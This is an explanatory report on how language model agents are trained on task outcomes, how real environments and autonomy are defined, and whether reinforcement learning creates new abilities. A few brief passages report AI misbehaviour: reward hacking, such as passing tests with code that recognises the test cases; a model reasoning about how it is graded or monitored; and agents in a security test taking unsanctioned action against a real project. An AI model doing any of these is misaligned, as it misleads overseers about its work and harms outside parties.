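# Forecasting when outcome-trained language model agents will act in real environments

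## How a language model is trained on task outcomes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Developers build today's leading models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to make these predictions on a very large body of text. In the second stage, developers have the model attempt tasks, score each attempt by its result, and adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). Companies deploy the resulting models as agents. Software runs the model in a loop in which it chooses an action, such as searching files, executing code or operating a web browser, receives the result, and chooses again.

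Researchers disagree about how far pretraining and outcome training together can take language model agents. Optimists point out that a pretrained model can already attempt a wide range of tasks. If outcome training improves performance on any of these tasks that a computer can score, and developers can keep supplying longer and harder ones, the same method should eventually produce agents that do extended work in settings nobody built for training and improve from the results. In mid-2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that the optimistic case rested entirely on RL being able to learn ever harder tasks. He leaned slightly towards pessimism about tasks whose results take hours or days to arrive. Much of the disagreement is about where the training signal comes from and when it disappears.

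### Pretraining

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, its network outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. During pretraining, a computer runs the network over real text and makes small changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, in which the network imitates whoever wrote the text.

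A language model learns to imitate a great deal of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and synthetic text from OpenAI's earlier models.

A next-token predictor can attempt tasks because so much of its training text records people doing them. Code repositories hold bug reports next to the changes that fixed them, and forum threads hold questions followed by answers. Predicting such text well takes some of the competence of the people who wrote it. Given a bug report and the faulty file, the network is likely to produce a fix, though often a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's pretrained model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a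 hard American mathematics competition for school students, at the start of RL, with no fine-tuning on worked examples in between. The score is low, but it shows that the model could already solve some problems, and outcome training needs some successes to work on.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only outputs text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program executes the commands in its output and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), a user owes Alice and Bob money for a trip and mentions that both have texted the amount. The model writes code that searches the phone's messages for "Alice" and a dollar sign. The environment runs the code and returns messages from two different Alices, one about the gym and one asking for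 a third of a $330 hotel bill. The model calculates that the share is $110, looks up the right Alice's payment account, sends the money, reads the confirmation and starts on Bob's payment.

The phone is simulated, has nine apps, and is part of a test suite called AppWorld. A task can take up to 40 exchanges. The apps hold up to 30 million tokens of data, so the model acts on the small part it has looked up.

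The environment is whatever the agent acts on, together with the rule that scores the result in training. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the final score. Zhang and colleagues point out that in older RL for chatbots, a rollout had a single step, with one prompt, one reply and one score. An agent's action, by contrast, changes the situation it faces next, and the agent sees only part of that situation.

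The network's parameters stay fixed during a rollout. The model can use what it has just read, because that text is part of its input, but nothing carries over to later rollouts until a training step changes the parameters.

### One training step

The trainer, meaning the software that runs the training, picks a batch of tasks and has the current model produce several independent rollouts of each from the same starting state. It also records the probability the model gave each token. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, calls generating rollouts by far the slowest part of the cycle, because the model must write every attempt token by token. A program then scores the finished rollouts. It runs tests on code, and for mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one. In the simplest scheme, it returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.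 A score for the end result alone is called an outcome reward, and an outcome reward that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward.

The trainer's aim is to raise J, the average reward over the rollouts that the model tends to produce. The policy-gradient formula, in the form that Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

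∇J = average over rollouts of [ A × ∇ log p(rollout) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and p(rollout) is the probability of the tokens the model wrote in that rollout. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of each of the rollout's tokens in the context where it occurred, and a negative advantage lowers it. The probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update splits into one term per token. Chen and colleagues leave out the tokens that came from the environment, which the model did not choose.

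"Better than expected" needs a baseline. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. In 2024 DeepSeek's researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with that network and uses the other rollouts of the same task:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Since all the rollouts share one task, comparing them accounts for the task's difficulty, which the second network would have had to estimate.

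Trainers usually also limit how far one step can move a token's probability, commonly to within 20% of its old value, so that a single lucky batch cannot badly damage the model. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that this limit slows the spread of unusual moves that work, because a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one step. The researchers loosened the upper limit to 28%. DeepSeek chose a limit so loose that it has almost no effect, which suggests that developers have not agreed on how tight the limit should be.

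### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose a program crashes whenever a user opens an empty file, and a model makes eight attempts at a fix. In two attempts, it adds a check to the function that reads the file, and all the tests pass. In three, it edits the wrong function. In two others, it stops the crash but breaks something else, and in the last, it runs out of steps. The two attempts that pass all the tests each receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0.

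The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The trainer raises the probabilities of the tokens in the two successes and lowers those in the six failures, weighting each success three times as heavily as each failure. The next time the trainer samples this task, attempts that go to the file-reading function should appear somewhat more often.

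The score does not identify which steps contributed to the result. Every token in a passing rollout gets the same +1.73, including those spent on a detour through an irrelevant file. Every token in a failing rollout gets −0.58, even if the model found the bug and only got the last edit wrong. Over many rollouts, detours appear about equally often in successes and failures, so their effects largely cancel. Steps that affect the outcome appear more often in one group than the other, so their effects do not cancel.

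Chen and colleagues observed this averaging in AppWorld. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on only 24 task scenarios, with six rollouts per task and the share of tests passed as the only reward. During training, the model began to consult the apps' documentation about 60% more often, and it gave up after a failed command about a third as often as before. Words such as "assuming" became about thirty times rarer in its written reasoning, though word counts are a rough proxy for a habit. Training did not score any of these habits directly. The trained model beat OpenAI's much larger o1 on the benchmark by 9 percentage points.

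Averaging over attempts is practical while they are short and take little compute. Lambert, in Interconnects, estimated that training attempts in mid-2025 used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and that the tasks people hoped to train on next would use 1 million to 100 million.

The strength of the lesson depends on how evenly the group splits. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when k of G attempts succeed, the update equals √(k(G − k)) / G times the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. For eight attempts the formulas give:

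| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Strength of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, no attempt did better than another. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change.

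Unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a task with probability p, all eight attempts in a group get the same result with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is about 10% when p is 1/4 and about 66% when p is 1/20. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal. *DAPO* discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This was the last of five changes it made in sequence to plain GRPO, and it brought the largest gain, raising the score on AIME from 42% to 50%.

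Resampling doesn't help with a task that the model never solves. Verma's first run had a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps. His later search agent also got no reward, because all its queries were malformed. After he trained it briefly on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts began to pass. Developers therefore look for tasks that the current model solves some of the time. Researchers still disagree about whether training on outcomes can create abilities that the pretrained model lacks.

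### Demonstrations and preferences

Outcome training took its place beside two older methods, and most developers use all three.

The older and simpler method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good responses, and the trainer raises the probability of every token in them, just as in pretraining. Every token provides a training signal, so progress is quick and steady. In one of Verma's runs, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. But imitation requires demonstrations, and DeepSeek's researchers argued that human examples also limit a model's performance by keeping it from exploring better approaches that people would not take. Outcome training instead uses the model's own attempts and selects among them by score.

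Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is closer to outcome training because it also scores the model's own responses. However, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. This suits qualities such as tone and helpfulness, for which nobody can write a test. But the reward model can give bad responses high scores, and training then pushes the language model towards those responses. Researchers call this reward hacking.

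DeepSeek kept reward models out of its reasoning training for that reason. It did use them for general conversation, with another of its models replacing the human judges of helpfulness. It limited this to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Verifiable rewards are harder to exploit, but far from immune. A model can pass the tests without fixing the bug by writing code that recognises the test cases, and Verma warns that if a reward has such a loophole, the model will sooner or later find it during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checking for a related habit, in which the model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. Verifiable rewards also don't cover every task, since a program can test a patch but has no comparable way to test whether a business plan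 was wise.

### From o1 to the models of 2026

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers used RL on language models mainly to fit them to human preferences. OpenAI's o1 became known in 2024 for long written reasoning trained by RL, but OpenAI disclosed little about the method. DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025. To train an experimental model, R1-Zero, it used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without having seen demonstrations of either. For the public R1 model, DeepSeek added rounds of imitation and preference training. OpenAI applied o1's methods to tasks with a browser and a code interpreter to make Deep Research, which compiles reports from the web. Lambert suspected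 that such training made the model more reliable at the short pieces of a long job, and that prompting and longer running times accounted for the rest of its performance on such jobs. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RL from verifiable rewards the de facto new major stage of training, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quoted.

The frontier models of late 2026 combine the same ingredients and work on much longer jobs. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to combined advances in pretraining, RL and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional environments. Experienced professionals helped create data representing real knowledge work. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run loosely specified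 engineering work for days and direct hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this comes from outcome training. Astra's system card confirms that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through RL, but leaves out the algorithm, the tasks and the amount of training. The open recipes of 2025 remain the best public guide to the mechanism, though the current details may well differ.

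## What counts as acting in a real environment and learning from it

Outcome training takes place in settings that a program can restart and score. Most forecasts about agents concern other settings, such as companies, public websites and software that people depend on. "Agents will act in the real world and learn from it" is too vague to be a forecast, because by late 2026 it was true on some readings and false on others. A usable forecast specifies the environment, how much help the agent gets and what would count as learning. For example, a forecaster might predict that by the end of a given year, an agent will maintain a company's live codebase for three months with a person stepping in at most once a week, and will fix more of the third month's bugs than it would have without the experience of the first two.

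### Real environments

Researchers use the word "environment" broadly. In *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) count even an agent's users and other agents as part of its environment. A simulated phone and a working bank are both environments in this sense. Several properties distinguish them, and a setting can have some of these properties without the others.

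The bank's state persists, so whatever an agent does on Monday, including its mistakes, is still in the records on Tuesday. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), the kind of task a learner faces then stays the same, but the situation drifts as a direct result of the agent's own earlier actions.

Nobody can return a real bank to an earlier state so that an agent can try a task again. GRPO depends on such resets because it compares a group of rollouts of the same task, which all have to begin from the same state. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that RL benchmarks often include an "oracle reset", which restores the environment for another attempt, and that algorithms developed with one can perform poorly without it.

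Some effects are irreversible. An environment without a reset can still have reversible effects. For example, a shop can refund one purchase, even though nobody can return the whole shop to the way it was that morning. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists sent messages, deleted records and completed purchases as examples of real side effects. The benchmarks it examined did not score whether an agent could undo them.

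In a real environment, other people react to what the agent does. For example, a maintainer might reject its code, or a website's owner might block it. Huang and colleagues observe that in most simulated settings, the environment changes only when the agent acts.

Results can also arrive late or be hard to interpret. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) listed nine obstacles to using RL in working systems, including long or unknown delays and reward functions that nobody has fully specified. A company that loses a customer may not find out for months, and may never learn which email caused the loss.

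Developers can simulate each of these properties. Huang and colleagues describe Meta's ARE platform, which changes through random or scheduled events while the agent is still thinking. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience, using 19 mock applications in which the effects of one assignment carry over to the next. But even with a faithful simulation, no one outside it has to live with the result. A real environment is therefore a setting whose state persists, which nobody can reset at will, and which matters to people outside the training run. Real environments vary in how irreversible the effects are, how much people react, and how late or unclear the results are, so some are much harder to learn in than others.

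The same properties make it hard to train agents at scale in real environments. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists the obstacles: attempts are slow and expensive, mistakes can be irreversible, feedback comes only after the action, and developers have trouble running many copies of a live service in parallel.

### How often a person steps in

An agent that asks permission for every click in a real environment is much less impressive than one that works there alone for a month. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes grading this difference by the agent's performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. The user's role suits a forecast best because other people can check it.

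*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Its example is a request for an account of how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the first level, the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and does part of the work. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the research. At the last two levels, an approver signs off on particular actions and an observer watches. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Forecasting how autonomously agents will act therefore partly means forecasting what companies will allow.

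Counting human interventions makes roles easier to compare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Anthropic employees using the coding agent Claude Code went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The figures come from one company's employees, who may also have changed what they asked the agent to do.

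The sensible measure of human intervention is the number of approvals, corrections and answers per finished job, because counting only one kind can mislead. Across Claude Code's users, newcomers let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Autonomy would therefore appear to rise with experience if only approvals were counted, and to fall if only interruptions were. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it.

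At the lowest degree of autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, a person corrects the agent or answers its questions several times per job. At the third, a person makes only a few important decisions, such as whether to merge code or make a payment. At the highest, nobody steps in until the job is done.

Limiting human decisions to a few points is practical if few actions are dangerous. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, about four of every 500 actions an agent takes would be irreversible, and a person could approve just those. The estimate is rough because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Also, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

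### Three kinds of learning from results

An agent can learn within one session. It might run a test, read the error and try something else, but it loses what it learned when the session ends.

An agent can also learn across sessions through stored notes. The surrounding program saves lessons in a file or database and adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later sessions. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for instance, a system turned feedback from each episode into short written insights and retrieved them in later episodes, without changing the model.

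The remaining option is to change the model's weights, or parameters. This counts as learning after deployment only if the experience used to change them comes from the agent's actual work.

*Continual Learning Exam* covers both lasting kinds in one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for what the surrounding program keeps, such as notes and saved procedures, and e for the latest experience. U is whatever procedure turns experience into an update. An agent that learns only through notes changes s but not θ. Learning within a session changes neither θ nor s unless something saves the lesson before the session ends.

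Keeping information is not enough. As *Continual Learning Exam* points out, persistent state lets an agent continue a piece of work but does not show that experience has made it more capable. An agent could save a thousand notes and repeat the same mistake. To find out, someone has to compare it with a copy that lacks the experience. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses a measure of this kind, called forward transfer, for a series of K stages:

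forward transfer = average, over stages k = 2 to K, of [ accuracy on stage k after learning from stages 1 to k − 1, minus the original model's accuracy on stage k ]

Suppose an agent handles customer complaints in January and February, then resolves 52% of those that arrive in March. A fresh copy resolves 40% of the same March complaints, so experience raised the agent's resolution rate by 12 percentage points. Comparing the agent's March and January rates would be less informative, because March's complaints might have been easier.

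Agents in 2026 can learn a little in this sense, but they have trouble continuing to learn as a job changes. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 simulated jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, whose weights stayed fixed, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs. These rates reflect the skill it started with as well as anything it learned during the jobs.

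### Hard cases

The definitions are most useful where the same agent moves between a practice setting and a live one.

| Setting | State outlasts the attempt | Anyone can reset it | Effects that are hard to undo | Outsiders react | Late or unclear results | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a disposable container | No | Yes | No | No | Rarely | No |
| The same agent in a live code repository | Yes | No | Some | Yes | Often | Yes |
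| Shopping agent on a copy of a website | No | Yes | No | No | Rarely | No |
| The same agent on the site itself | Yes | No | Some | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Agent following weeks of recorded news | Within the simulation | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Safety test with open internet access | Yes | Only the test machine | Possible | Yes | Possible | Yes, once it acts outside |

A container is a sealed, disposable copy of a computer's software. The trainer can start a thousand of them with the same bug, score the attempts and delete everything. An agent may work alone in one for hours and learn a good deal within the session, but this is still practice rather than action in a real environment.

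When that agent has access to a live repository, its changes become part of software that other people use. Agents already do this on a large scale. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five commercial agents, along with a matched human baseline. The changes came from 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Proposals from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. Maintainers later reversed 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for changes by people. A trainer who had scored the Codex changes as successes when maintainers accepted them would have been wrong about those reversed changes.

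*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 proposals by hand and concluded that acceptance or rejection alone is also not enough to judge the agent. A maintainer may reject good code because of how the project runs, or fix bad code and then accept it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Watanabe and colleagues that maintainers accepted most of Claude Code's proposals, but nearly half only after human revision. So by 2025, coding agents were acting in real environments, where a person usually decided what to accept and often fixed the work first.

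The shopping agent shows how outsiders can change the task. *WebHarbor* (2026) provides copies of 153 websites that developers can reset after each attempt. About a third of its 3,518 tasks involve a change, such as a booking, that lasts only until the next reset. The same researchers found that, on live sites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one established benchmark. Site owners can also go to court, which copies of their sites don't reproduce. In March 2026, a US judge temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agents from Amazon. An appeals court overturned the ban in August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the agents could still shop there after a further ruling in September.

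Recorded data imitates a real environment more closely. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents act from time to time over simulated weeks while real news, market data and social media posts arrive in their original order. An agent has to decide when to act and may not find out until much later whether it was right, which makes this a good test of patience and timing. But because the events are recorded, the agent cannot move a price or change the news, so this is a poor test of how it deals with people who respond to it.

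A developer's intentions also do not determine whether an environment is real. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against a real software project. Those actions took place in a real environment, although the exercise was a test.

In all the live cases, agents' ability to learn lags behind their ability to act. Agents adapt within a session, and products such as Codex can store notes and procedures between sessions. Some models' weights are also updated from live use, but only in narrow forms. For example, one code-completion model learns which edits people accept from all its users at once. Agents that learn about one company by working there, as an employee would, and retain that knowledge in their weights are forecast but don't exist yet.

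### The scaling argument in seven premises

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the leading laboratories are betting on training models on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments. The bet, as he understands it, is that this will give the models general problem-solving skill, including the ability to make progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. On this view, more training will fix the models' present weaknesses, such as their need for enormous amounts of training data. Patel is doubtful, but he summarises the optimists' view fairly.

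The conclusion at stake is that agents will soon do long jobs in real environments, with few interventions, and get better at them from the results. It rests on seven premises:

1. **Pretraining gives a usable start.** The pretrained model succeeds at some tasks some of the time. Where it never does, agents will be limited to work for which developers can supply demonstrations or easier tasks first.
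2. **Outcome rewards add ability.** Training lets the model do things that it could not have done before, even in many attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more dependable, agents can still become reliable at a great deal of ordinary work, but new abilities will have to come from elsewhere.
3. **More compute keeps adding it.** Further spending on outcome training continues to bring worthwhile gains. If the gains run out, agents will stay useful at roughly the level where that happens, until somebody finds a better method.
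4. **Developers can build practice versions of enough tasks.** The tasks must be restartable and have results that a program can score. If only software, mathematics and similar fields qualify, the result is a set of very strong specialists.
5. **The skill carries over.** Practice in copies improves work in real environments, including kinds of work that nobody practised. If it doesn't, agents will do well wherever a faithful copy exists, and every new field will need its own.
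6. **The agent can learn from what happens after deployment.** It picks up what is particular to a job and keeps it for as long as the job lasts. Without this, a company gets a capable newcomer every morning and has to write down whatever the newcomer should know.
7. **The pace continues.** The money, chips and ideas behind recent progress keep coming. If they slow down, the conclusion may still be right, but forecasts that extend the recent trend will be too early.

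The first three premises together support only the modest conclusion that agents will keep improving at tasks developers can restart and score. Adding practice versions of more tasks broadens the range of work agents can learn, and transfer extends their skills to tasks they haven't practiced. With learning after deployment, they can also improve at their particular job. The last premise supports the claim that this will happen soon.

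Someone who thinks each of the seven premises is 90% likely should be less than 90% confident in the conclusion. If the premises were independent, all seven would hold with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. But the conclusion doesn't depend fully on every premise, because some can partly replace others. If developers could build practice versions of nearly all valuable work, agents would need little transfer to new kinds of work. Weak transfer would also matter less if agents could quickly learn unfamiliar work by doing it.

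What the argument must assume about learning after deployment depends on which kind of learning is enough. The optimists in Patel's summary think learning within a session may be enough. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, and if six months of experience fitted into the model's input, the agent could learn the job without any change to its weights. Patel replies that this stored experience would keep growing with every user and every month, and that lasting expertise requires compressing it into the weights. He also doubts that practice in copied environments can teach a model to build a business or win an election, because one attempt may take years and nobody can repeat it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

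## Whether outcome rewards create new abilities or sharpen existing ones

Some researchers doubt that outcome rewards add any ability. They think training only sharpens a model, meaning that it more reliably finds solutions it could already produce. A pretrained model that solves a problem in 3 out of 100 attempts might solve it in 60 after training, but it still couldn't solve a problem that it never solved before. If outcome training only sharpens, pretraining limits what agents can do, however many tasks developers build for them to practise on.

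### Pass@k

The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include a correct one:

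estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training then raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The trained model has a pass@1 of 45%, but its pass@256 is only 50%. It is the better choice for a single attempt, although it can solve fewer problems. If base models generally catch up as the number of attempts grows, the trained models' extra successes must come mostly from problems that the base models could already solve.

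### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models from the Qwen and Llama families, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models trained on outcome rewards. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, and mathematics problems with pictures. In almost every comparison, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the starting model caught up and usually overtook it when each had tens or hundreds of attempts.

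In one run, they used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
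| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model's first-attempt success rate on its training problems more than quadrupled, while the share it could solve at all fell slightly. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that looked guessable and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest ones left. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one sound solution. The pattern also held in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

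A model of the same size that had learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k, so network size did not limit the outcome-trained models. Yue and colleagues restricted their claim to the training methods of the time, and suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might create new abilities.

### Longer training and combined skills

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, followed the suggestion to train for longer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which builds on the method, credits *ProRL* with showing that performance can keep rising over thousands of RL steps. Liu and colleagues also argued that their model learned to solve some problems that its base model could not, even with extensive sampling.

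Two papers from October 2025 made *ProRL*'s results look less impressive. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) started with 53,682 mathematics problems and kept 181, each of which at least one of about twenty open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The model released with *ProRL* did poorly on these problems, even with 1,024 attempts. *BroRL* (2025) found that a later version of the model had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. Roughly 134 more hours of the same training left its mathematics score at about 62 and slightly lowered its score on reasoning puzzles. Sampling more attempts per problem during training brought further gains.

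Failing 1,024 times doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 1,024 about 36% of the time. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts the base model could produce anything, including a proof of any provable theorem. The claim that outcome rewards only sharpen existing abilities is therefore trivially true unless it specifies a limit on the number of attempts.

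Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that training can build new skills out of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with a model that had basic skills and used RL to teach it to combine them. They found that the ability to combine carried over to a second task, as long as the model had already learned that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect.

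Models seem to need practice at combining skills, even when they have learned each skill separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed problems that required both. They scored close to zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports better results from joining two problems into one, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% for one trained on single problems. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Developers who want agents to handle whole workflows should therefore probably train them on whole workflows.

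### What the 2026 experiments found

Ordinary pretraining data is so large that it is hard to know which skills a model had before RL. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small network from scratch on an invented set of rules for replacing letters. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In RL, the model was rewarded only for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems.

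At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", although its pretraining contained only single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 27 of 40 problems at the easiest level that required shortcuts and 4 of 40 at the hardest, in 16 attempts. Before RL, it rarely solved any of these problems in 1,024 attempts.

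This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can create a procedure that the model did not have in any practical sense. But the new procedures were compressed versions of old ones. The model already knew every rule, and only the token limit had kept it from solving the problems. Shortcuts also largely failed to appear unless the pretraining data contained reductions that followed one another, even if it contained many isolated reductions.

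In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies emerge from RL. They taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. Some copies learned to work forwards, some to work backwards, and some to do both. Working forwards suits calculating a result, and working backwards suits finding an unknown starting number. After RL on longer problems, the copies that knew one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while those that knew both passed 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem.

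The older result has also held up on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems for which a small model's default answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

"Sharpening" is a poor description of what training does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose AIME score had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% through RL. They first tried to get the same gain without training, by sampling to favour the base model's more probable answers, but this brought no consistent improvement. They then let the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in an average answer, and recovered 90% of the gain. Just making the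 base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. RL had changed a small number of token choices, and the base model could continue competently from them.

The experiments suggest that outcome training selects, improves and combines skills learned in pretraining. Some of the combinations are new by any practical standard, but none of the experiments shows outcome rewards producing a skill whose components the model lacked. The experiments used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters and mostly short problems, so they provide little evidence about the limits of outcome training for the largest models.

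### Finding the first success

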